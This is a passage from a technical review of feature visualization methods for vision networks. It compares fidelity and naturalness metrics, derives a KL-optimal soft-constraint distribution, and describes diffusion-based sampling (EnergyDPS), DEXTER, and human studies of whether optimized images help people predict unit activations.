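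The test covered 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50, with three optimized images from each method for each neuron. For each neuron, the controls were the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.3073 | −0.8120 |
| MACO | 0.2561 | −0.9678 |
| VITAL | 0.5556 | 0.1587 |

On average, MACO images lost about three quarters of their comparisons with the top photographs. The top photographs are a strict standard. Many hidden units barely respond to random photographs, so almost any optimized image could get an AUC near 1 if those were the controls.

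Görgün and colleagues treat higher AUC and MAD as better, but neither measures naturalness. A noise pattern that activates the neuron more than every photograph would get a perfect AUC of 1. An image that reproduced the activations of the top photographs would get an AUC of about 0.5 and a MAD of about 0. VITAL's results are close to those values, which its objective is partly designed to produce.

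A third kind of measure scores how good an image looks without using reference photographs. *DEXTER* uses CLIP-IQA, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with the phrases "Good photo." and "Bad photo." and converts the two similarities into a probability for "Good photo." On class images, DEXTER scored 0.94 and DiffExplainer, an earlier method that also steers a text-to-image model, scored 0.89. An optimization method from 2015 scored 0.37.

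A good photograph of the wrong thing would score well on this measure. *DEXTER* therefore adds a version that inserts the class name into both phrases, as in "Good photo of a cat" and "Bad photo of a cat". But the probability depends only on the difference between the two similarities. If the word "cat" adds the same amount to both, it cancels out, and a good photograph of a lorry could still get a high score for "cat". This version also can't be used for a hidden unit, which has no class name to insert.

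### The closest distribution with a given activation

Zhou and colleagues replace the search for one best image with a search for a distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images and q the distribution that is to illustrate the unit. They measure the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = the average, over images from q, of ln( q(x) / p(x) )

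The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose q keeps only one in every 100 natural images, without changing their relative proportions. Each of those images is then 100 times as common in q as in p, so the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. The measure applies only to distributions, because a single image has no finite divergence from a continuous distribution.

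The task is to make KL(q‖p) as small as possible while the average activation under q is at least m. The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every natural image stays possible, but images with higher activations become more common. The number β controls how strongly.

A short calculation shows why this is the solution. The definition of q_β gives ln(q_β/p) = βs − ln Z. For any other distribution q, we can split ln(q/p) into ln(q/q_β) + ln(q_β/p). Averaging over q then gives

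KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (average of s under q) − ln Z

Choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m. Every permitted q has an average of at least m, so the last two terms sum to at least βm − ln Z. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals q_β. The divergence is therefore smallest at q = q_β, where it equals βm − ln Z. Raising β always raises the average activation unless s is constant, so only one β fits. If natural images already have an average of m or more, β is 0 and q is p.

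The usual alternative is to keep only the images above an activation threshold. Its divergence is −ln of the share of images that remain. The following made-up stripe detector compares the two:

| Image | Activation | Natural share | Above threshold | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes | 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| Faint stripes | 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| Bold stripes | 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
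| Average activation | | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Divergence (nats) | | 0 | 2.30 | 1.51 |

Here exp(β) is 11, so the soft constraint multiplies the natural shares by 1, 11 and 121 before rescaling them to 100%. It reaches the same average as the threshold with a smaller divergence.

The same happens if activations on natural images have a standard normal distribution and the target average is 3. Multiplying the bell curve exp(−s²/2) by exp(βs) gives another bell curve with the same width, centred on β, so β must be 3 to meet the soft constraint. Then ln Z is β²/2 = 4.5, and the divergence is 3 × 3 − 4.5 = 4.5 nats.

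When only images above an activation threshold are kept, their average activation reaches 3 at a threshold of about 2.69. Only about one natural image in 283 exceeds that threshold, so the divergence is ln 283, or about 5.65 nats. Half of the kept images have activations between 2.69 and 2.92. Zhou and colleagues call this crowding near the threshold "boundary bias", because the supposedly strong examples are largely images that barely qualified.

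The thresholded distribution is also more sensitive than the soft one to the exact target average. Zhou and colleagues measure this with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By their formulas, raising the target average from 3 to 3.01 changes the thresholded distribution by about 0.033 and the soft one by about 0.004.

A test of the idea used points in a plane that form four clusters, and scored each point from 0 to 8 based on its direction. At an average score of 7, the soft constraint stayed closer to the original distribution than the threshold did, with a total variation distance of 0.51 compared with 0.62.

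Zhou and colleagues prove in general that the soft constraint never has the larger divergence when both methods reach the same average, because the thresholded distribution is one of the candidates in the minimization. The proof doesn't establish that soft constraints give better explanations. In the stripe example, 29% of the images have no stripes, and the detector doesn't respond to them. The threshold is better for someone who wants every image to activate the unit, and Zhou and colleagues also prove that the thresholded distribution is the closest one under that stricter requirement.

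The formula also gives the trade-off between average activation and divergence. In the normal case the divergence is m²/2, so doubling the target average from 3 to 6 quadruples the divergence, from 4.5 to 18 nats. More generally, β is the extra divergence for each further unit of average activation, and it grows as the target rises.

### Sampling with a diffusion model

Nobody can write down p for real photographs, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model to approximate it. Such a model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. EnergyDPS adds a push toward higher activation:

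1. The diffusion model predicts the finished image, x̂₀, from the current noisy image xᵢ.
2. It uses this prediction to take its ordinary step to a slightly less noisy image, x′.
3. The network under study processes x̂₀, and a backward pass finds how to change xᵢ so that s(x̂₀) rises.
4. The method adds this change to x′, giving xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢβ∇s(x̂₀), where ζᵢ sets the step size and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to xᵢ.

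Sampling exactly from q_β would need a slightly different push at every noise level, and calculating that push requires a ratio of two unknown distributions. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the ideal push would be exact, but EnergyDPS replaces it with the derivative for the predicted finished image, so the proof doesn't cover the method as they run it. They also switch the push off whenever the activation passes a preset cap, which is another departure from q_β.

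The EnergyDPS tests used features from a transcoder trained on layer 20 in the second stage of a convolutional DINOv3. A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and this one's encoder also takes in neighbouring positions. Each feature's grid of activations was reduced to one number by adding 0.3 times the highest activation to 0.7 times the mean of the positive part. This mix reportedly gave fewer repetitive textures than the highest activation alone.

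The comparison covered 100 randomly chosen features with high activations. DiffExplainer adjusted five artificial "words" in a prompt for Stable Diffusion, and MACO ran for 1,000 steps. The researchers tuned all three methods to reach a similar activation, so that none could look more natural just by activating the feature less. They scored the images with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two quality measures that need no reference image. Higher scores are better on both. NRQM was developed to judge enlarged photographs.

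| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |

The highest mean activation is only 8% above the lowest, so the large quality gaps are meaningful. EnergyDPS scores clearly best on QualiCLIP, and people who rated the same sets of images also preferred it. On NRQM, it differs from DiffExplainer by only 0.04, and without a measure of spread we can't tell whether that gap is real.

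The paper's text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM score as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's. That matches feature 9863, one of the two features the paper lists separately, where EnergyDPS scores 8.86, MACO 8.16 and DiffExplainer 3.89, but it doesn't match the average over 100 features.

The other methods also rank differently on the two quality measures. MACO scores better than DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP but much worse on NRQM, so a ranking based on one measure alone would be unreliable.

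EnergyDPS's lead over MACO on QualiCLIP also varies with depth. In layer 5, EnergyDPS scored 0.7187 and MACO 0.4440, but in layer 25 they scored 0.4283 and 0.4274. EnergyDPS led on NRQM in both layers.

Scores for two more sets of images would make the comparison easier to interpret. The photographs that activate each feature most would show how real images score at that activation, and images from the diffusion model without guidance toward the feature would show how much of the score comes from the generator alone.

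### What the generator adds and hides

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, and the results suggest that the generator contributes a lot to the quality scores. QualiCLIP fell from 0.5791 to 0.4790 and NRQM from 6.7821 to 6.7421. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the images and make the explanations worse. But the face model still beat MACO on both measures, even though faces are a poor match for features that respond to wings or tennis courts. High quality scores therefore don't require a prior suited to the feature. The paper doesn't list the activations for this run, so they may not have matched those in the other runs.

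Zhou and colleagues also measured how far EnergyDPS's images move from those its generator makes without a push as the push gets stronger. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, they used the kernel distance to compare 2,000 images at each strength with 2,000 made without a push.

| Images | Mean activation | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|
| A second set without a push | 0.001 | 0.32 |
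| EnergyDPS, weak push | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| EnergyDPS, medium push | 10.28 | 49.47 |
| EnergyDPS, strong push | 16.17 | 64.66 |

This resembles the trade-off in the MACO ablation, but a rising distance doesn't necessarily mean the images are unnatural. A set of photographs that all contained hearts would also differ from a random set. To tell whether EnergyDPS images are unnatural, a researcher would have to compare them with photographs that activate the feature equally strongly. That becomes harder as the target activation approaches the dataset maximum, because few such photographs exist.

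A more basic objection is that a diffusion prior hides unnatural features that the network really uses. The formula for q_β shows how this would happen. For two images A and B,

q_β(A) / q_β(B) = ( p(A) / p(B) ) × exp( β(s(A) − s(B)) )

If two images activate the unit equally, the more natural one appears more often, in the same ratio as in p. With β = 3, as in the normal example, an image a million times rarer in p than another must have an activation 4.6 higher to appear equally often. An image that the generator can't produce never appears, whatever its activation.

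This preference for common images is reasonable if p describes the photographs that the network processes, because a pattern that almost never occurs in them can't explain much of the network's behaviour on them. However, the generator's distribution differs from that of those photographs. In the earlier watermark example, the watermark is common in the classifier's training photographs, but a generator trained on other pictures may be unable to draw it.

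Zhou and colleagues concede this weakness and call their method an approximation rather than a complete solution. They add that readers should interpret the images relative to the chosen prior.

Another of their experiments shows how much a second objective can change a picture. They added a reward for matching a CLIP description of a great white shark, while keeping the feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7. As the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, the content of the images changed greatly. Zhou and colleagues use this result to argue against mixing in outside goals. But the diffusion prior enters the formula in the same way as the shark reward, since

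q(x) ∝ exp( ln p(x) + βs(x) + ηf(x) )

where f is the CLIP score and η its weight. A prior has a better justification than a shark, because the network does process natural images. Still, the experiment shows that many different pictures can produce the same activation, so matching activations doesn't settle which picture is faithful. Repeating the search with several generators would help, because details that change with the generator probably don't come from the unit.

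### Prompts and features inside a generator

*DEXTER* restricts its search even more than EnergyDPS, to images that Stable Diffusion draws from a few ordinary words. For classes, it measures success as the number of generated images, out of 100, that activate the target class. This number averaged 75.4 over 30 classes, compared with 64.7 when the prompt was just the class name. Nearly all of the gain came from 15 classes for which the classifier relies on incidental features such as the background, where the average rose from 43.1 to 63.0. For the other 15, it rose only from 86.4 to 87.9. Optimizing the prompt therefore helps most when the class name doesn't describe the features the classifier uses.

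*DEXTER* relies on human judgment for features in the penultimate layer. A hundred people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps showing which regions of photographs matter to each feature. They judged DEXTER's images closer in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's closer in shape, texture and colour. This tests whether an image resembles the highlighted regions, not how strongly it activates the feature.

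Strong activation and naturalness do not always go together. When Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER on feature 9863 of DINOv3, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This result covers a single feature and comes from the developers of a competing method, but it is plausible because few short phrases describe a particular curve or texture precisely enough to activate a feature that responds to it. The equation used to derive q_β also shows how much restricting a search to prompts can increase divergence from p. Any distribution q that reaches the target average has a divergence from p that exceeds the minimum by at least KL(q‖q_β), so the excess is large if no prompt comes close to q_β.

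Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, study features inside a Stable Diffusion image generator fine-tuned on pictures in 50 styles. They optimize the compressed code that the generator decodes into an image, and compare single channels with sparse autoencoder features in the same layer. They judge the results by eye because, they say, there is no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is to people.

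The reported activations are a poor guide to how readable the images are. A channel and a sparse autoencoder feature both reached roughly three times their normal activation, but only the feature's images showed a clear pattern. The channel reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, and its images mixed fur, paws and noses from various animals. The feature reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and its images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right.

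In this study, searches that started from random noise produced noise for every channel and feature tested. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore started from a picture that the generator made while they artificially amplified the feature. They chose the other settings by looking at the results. For one feature, stronger random shifts and rotations turned a muddy texture into cables like those in the dataset examples. Regularization can thus help a search find a clearer pattern as well as limit activation. But if researchers keep the settings whose images look best, clear images are weaker evidence that the feature is simple.

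Naturalness would be the wrong standard for the diagonal strokes. The pictures that activate the feature most have no object or texture in common, only a diagonal composition, which is hard to notice among such varied content. The optimized image makes the diagonal obvious by leaving out almost everything else, so it would probably be far from any of those pictures in a network's embedding. Mirroring the pictures left to right would be a direct test, because it reverses the diagonal but keeps the objects, colours and textures. If the feature responds to that diagonal, its activation should fall.

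## Do good scores help anyone predict what the unit does?

Methods with better scores have usually helped people more, but there seems to be no evidence that a better score for a particular image makes its unit easier to predict. In the usual test, a participant studies images that illustrate a unit, then predicts which of two new photographs, called queries, activates the unit more. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

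Accuracy above 50% doesn't prove that the images helped, because the queries can give the answer away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, therefore subtracts the accuracy of people who see no explanation:

explanation utility = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without)

In a pilot study by Fel and colleagues, both queries were copies of one photograph, with a square covering a different part of each. One square often covered only background, and participants who saw no optimized images still chose correctly 83% of the time. If optimized images had raised accuracy to 90%, their utility would have been only 7 percentage points.

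### Optimized images or photographs?

Borowski and colleagues were the first to test whether people can predict the activations of hidden units, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed ten participants two sets of reference images, one that strongly activates a channel of Inception V1 and one that activates it least. Participants then chose which of two query images would also strongly activate the channel, rated their confidence and learned the right answer. They were correct 82% of the time with optimized images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. Accuracy was close to 50% without reference images, so optimized images raised it by roughly 30 points and photographs by roughly 40. Participants also gave correct answers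 about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for an optimized image and 73% for a photograph. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones, so careful selection of channels doesn't explain the benefit.

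The task was deliberately easy, with queries taken from the extreme ends of each channel's activation range. Borowski and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for photographs with more similar activations. Photographs may also have had an unfair advantage as examples because the queries were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that the goal is to explain how units respond to natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer photographs when choosing an explanation, but it doesn't explain why optimized images did worse. Optimized images may contain less information about the channel, or people may find it hard to match a strange texture to a photograph.

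People can also choose correctly between two extreme photographs without knowing which part of a photograph matters. In the earlier example of cows on grass, someone who wrongly believed that the grass unit detected cows would still choose a cow in a field over a kitchen. *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) introduced the task with covered photographs to address this. If one square hides the cow and the other hides the grass, someone with that mistaken belief would choose wrongly.

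On this harder task, accuracy was 68% with optimized images and 60% with no images, a utility of only 8 points. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with alternatives such as strongly activating photographs. Photographs no longer did better than optimized images, but optimized images had no real advantage either, even though they are supposed to be good at isolating causes.

### Prediction with newer methods

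Fel and colleagues used the covered-photograph task to compare methods they had also scored. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, which left 174. Each person saw Fourier images, MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, or no images. The 57 trials covered 19 class logits in each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. In the pilot, one of the squares had often covered background, and the researchers then moved it onto another object or another part of the same object.

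The differences are in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. MACO without the map scored 0.92 higher than no images, which multiplies the odds by e^0.92 ≈ 2.5. With the map, the difference was 0.69, which about doubles the odds. Both versions did significantly better than Fourier. Fourier did not differ significantly from no images, although the reported contrasts imply that it was 0.26 higher.

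For someone who is right 60% of the time without images, these differences would raise accuracy to 79% with MACO without the map, 75% with MACO and the map, and 66% with Fourier. Fourier images may therefore give a small benefit that the study couldn't reliably detect.

MACO's lead agrees with its better plausibility, FID and transferability scores, but this is a single comparison between two methods, and a score unrelated to usefulness would match the result half the time by chance. The transparency map improved the plausibility score in the ablation on FlexiViT, but participants did no better with it, and if anything slightly worse.

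The ViT was the hardest network to predict, with log-odds of a correct prediction 0.49 below ResNet50 and 0.35 below VGG16. This comparison includes the people who saw no images, so the ViT's queries may have been harder to begin with. The analysis also assumed that each method helps equally on every network. A version without that assumption fitted the data almost equally well, so it is unclear whether MACO helps less on a ViT.

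When the unit is a class logit, people can also succeed without learning much about the network. Someone who recognizes a crocodile in the optimized image can choose the photograph in which the crocodile is less covered. The word "crocodile" might have helped just as much, but no group saw only the class name. The result therefore shows that MACO images convey something useful about the class, but they may not convey which features of a crocodile the network uses.

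Görgün and colleagues ran a smaller study with the same kind of task, using four class units and nine hidden neurons of ResNet50. The 42 participants chose correctly in the following percentages of trials:

| Method | Class units | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 95.24 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | – |
| MACO | 92.86 | 88.89 |
| Fourier | 90.48 | 87.30 |

VITAL did best, but its lead over MACO on class units is three answers, which could easily be chance. The percentages for class units correspond to 42, 42, 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42. For hidden neurons, they correspond to 120, 112 and 110 out of 126, which is somewhat better evidence but comes from only nine neurons.

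The study reports no results for people who saw no images, so nobody can calculate any method's utility. If the queries were as easy as those in the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people could have achieved most of the 90% for Fourier without seeing its images.

How well CLIP recognizes a method's images can be only loosely related to how well they help people predict what a unit does. CLIP failed to recognize most of MACO's ResNet50 images, yet people who saw MACO images chose correctly in 39 of 42 trials. CLIP also recognized VITAL images much more reliably than DeepInversion images, but people scored 100% on the prediction task with both methods. An image can help people make an easy choice even when CLIP can't pick the right class out of 1,000, and a harder task might have separated VITAL from DeepInversion.

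### Ratings don't test prediction

The main user study by Görgün and colleagues had 58 participants and three tasks. Participants rated how well an image fitted a class name, rated how well an image for a hidden neuron fitted the crops that most activate that neuron, and described an image in their own words. The researchers then used a text encoder to measure how close each description was to the true class name.

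VITAL led on all three tasks. It received roughly ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5 out of 5) as the other methods. On the description task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher, and its fifth percentile was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

Participants in these tasks never had to predict how a unit would respond to a new photograph. Even if a cat logit relied on a watermark, they would still rate a clear picture of a cat highly for "cat" and describe it correctly. The task with hidden neurons also favours VITAL, because VITAL is optimized to match reference images like the crops participants saw. The description task is the most convincing of the three, since participants had no class name or reference images to guide them.

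Zhou and colleagues also showed four people and two AI models sets of four images for each of 100 DINOv3 features. The raters were not told which method had made the images. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear the shared concept was on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
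| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

EnergyDPS scores best in these ratings, as it does on QualiCLIP and NRQM. The two quality measures rank the other methods in different orders, and people rated those methods almost equally. Gemini, however, rated MACO well above DiffExplainer, so an AI rater can't automatically replace a person.

The descriptions were also most consistent for EnergyDPS, with a weighted variance of 0.25 in CLIP's text embedding, compared with 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists agreement between people as a separate measure from explanation utility. This separation is useful because people can agree on a wrong description. For example, if a generator added a tennis ball to every picture for a feature that responds to green courts, everyone might describe the feature as "tennis ball."

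### Scores for individual units

None of these human studies correlates a fidelity score with prediction accuracy unit by unit, and comparing methods can't replace that test. Suppose one method makes images for two units with transferability scores of 80% and 90%, and people predict both units with 75% accuracy. Another method's images score 30% and 40%, and people predict both units with 60% accuracy. The method with higher scores leads to better predictions, but within each method, people predict the higher-scoring unit no better than the other.

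Much of the human data for such a test already exists. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released more than 130,000 responses to prediction tasks, each with a choice, a confidence rating and a reaction time. The paper offers them for developing automated measures and tries two simple ones. One is whether a unit's activation has a clear peak in one part of the image, and the other is whether the unit is active on only a few images. Neither was meaningfully related to how well people predicted the unit's behavior.

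Researchers could calculate plausibility or pathway similarity for the optimized images in such experiments and repeat the analysis. They would need many units, because accuracy estimates for single units are noisy. With 30 responses and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the prediction task with their Machine Interpretability Score. A model of visual similarity replaces the human participant. It compares the two queries with photographs that activate the unit strongly and photographs that activate it weakly, then chooses the query that looks more like the strong examples. The score reflects how reliably the model chooses correctly for that unit. It correlated well with existing human results, and the researchers confirmed its predictions in a new experiment with people.

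The researchers then applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, far more than people could test. They also used it to follow how units change during training. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

The Machine Interpretability Score doesn't measure the fidelity of optimized images, because its examples are photographs. A high score means that the photographs that activate a unit look alike in a way the similarity model can use. A researcher could replace the examples with optimized images, but would have to check the new score against human performance again, because the similarity model might match them to photographs better or worse than people do.

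*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a related approach. It converts the images that illustrate a concept into embeddings, then calculates how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several distinct meanings. User studies in the paper compare these measures with human perception. Like the Machine Interpretability Score, these measures could help researchers choose which units to study, but they don't replace a prediction test for the optimized images.

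### The limit of knowing only the extremes

Even a perfect search for the highest activation leaves most of a unit's behaviour unknown. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for someone who knows four things about a unit: the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations. That person could simply guess the midpoint for every other image:

g = (f_min + f_max) / 2

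Since every activation lies between the two extremes, this guess is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no method of predicting from these four facts can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, even if the person also knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let an "image" be a single number x between 0 and 1, and suppose a unit's response has its minimum, 0, at x = 0.2 and its maximum, 1, at x = 0.8. At least two units fit this description. Unit A stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.8. Unit B starts rising at x = 0.2 and reaches 1 by x = 0.5.

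| x | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, the units differ by the full range. If someone guesses g there, the errors for the two units add up to at least 1, because |0 − g| + |1 − g| ≥ 1. So at least one error is 0.5 or more, which is no better than what guessing the midpoint guarantees. Someone who knows only the extremes can't even tell whether the activation at x = 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum. A second theorem extends this result to the same broad classes of functions.

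Both units also reach their extremes at other values of x, but the argument doesn't depend on this. If the flat parts were tilted slightly, the units would reach their extremes only at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, and at x = 0.5 one unit's activation would be 0.01 and the other's 0.99. Any single guess for the activation at x = 0.5 would then be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of the units.

Units A and B share the same optimized image, so any score that depends only on that image and a fixed set of photographs is identical for both. Even with a perfect plausibility score, someone couldn't work out which unit they had.

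Knowing how quickly the unit's activation can change can help. Suppose it can't change by more than 2 for each unit of x. At x = 0.5, which is 0.3 from each extreme, the activation can be at most 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 and at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the midpoint guess is wrong by at most 0.1. This limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant from the earlier discussion of adversarial training, and it is why Geirhos and colleagues expect optimized images to be more reliable for networks with a small enough constant.

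It helps less to assume that the function is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The theorem for convex functions still allows an error of a quarter of the range. Two points determine a linear function of one input, but with several inputs and a limited pixel range, even linear units can share both extremes and differ elsewhere. The earlier linear unit with a ratio of 79 is easier to predict. Its optimized image is a scaled copy of its weights, so someone who knows that the unit is linear can predict its response to every photograph.

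### Are trained networks easier to predict?

The theorems rule out only guarantees, so they are compatible with the 82% accuracy in the study by Borowski and colleagues. People add assumptions, such as expecting a unit that responds to one picture of feathers to respond to others. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such assumptions may be right for a particular unit. But they argue that another possible unit has the same extremes and behaves differently, and that the observer has no known way to tell in advance which of the two it is.

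Trained networks may be more predictable than these worst cases. The theorems are about the single worst prediction over all possible images, including noise that no camera would produce, whereas a prediction study measures average accuracy on photographs, for units that training produced. If training rarely produces units like A when people expect B, optimized images could be useful despite the theorems.

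Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple functions, not contrived ones that a network would never learn. But simple functions can still be rare, and they leave open how often ordinary training produces such units, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn. The same limit applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since these also show only a few high points of the function. Because the limit applies to both kinds of image, it can't explain why photographs sometimes help people more than optimized images do.

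Relying on kind networks also assumes that nobody has altered them so that their visualizations mislead while their behaviour on photographs stays the same.

Simpler units may be easier to predict. For 84 units of Inception V1, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients, the directions in which the activation rises fastest. For a linear unit, the direction never changes, so the angle is 0. They compared the average angle over the first few steps with the accuracy of people who had seen optimized images of the same units. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.001), so people tended to do better on units with smaller angles.

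This supports the reply only weakly. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks, and it weakened when the researchers included later steps of the search. They also examined many path lengths, so the p-value for the strongest result probably overstates the evidence. A second measure, the distance between the search path and a straight line from start to finish, had a correlation of 0.02 with human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear, then testing whether people predict their units better.
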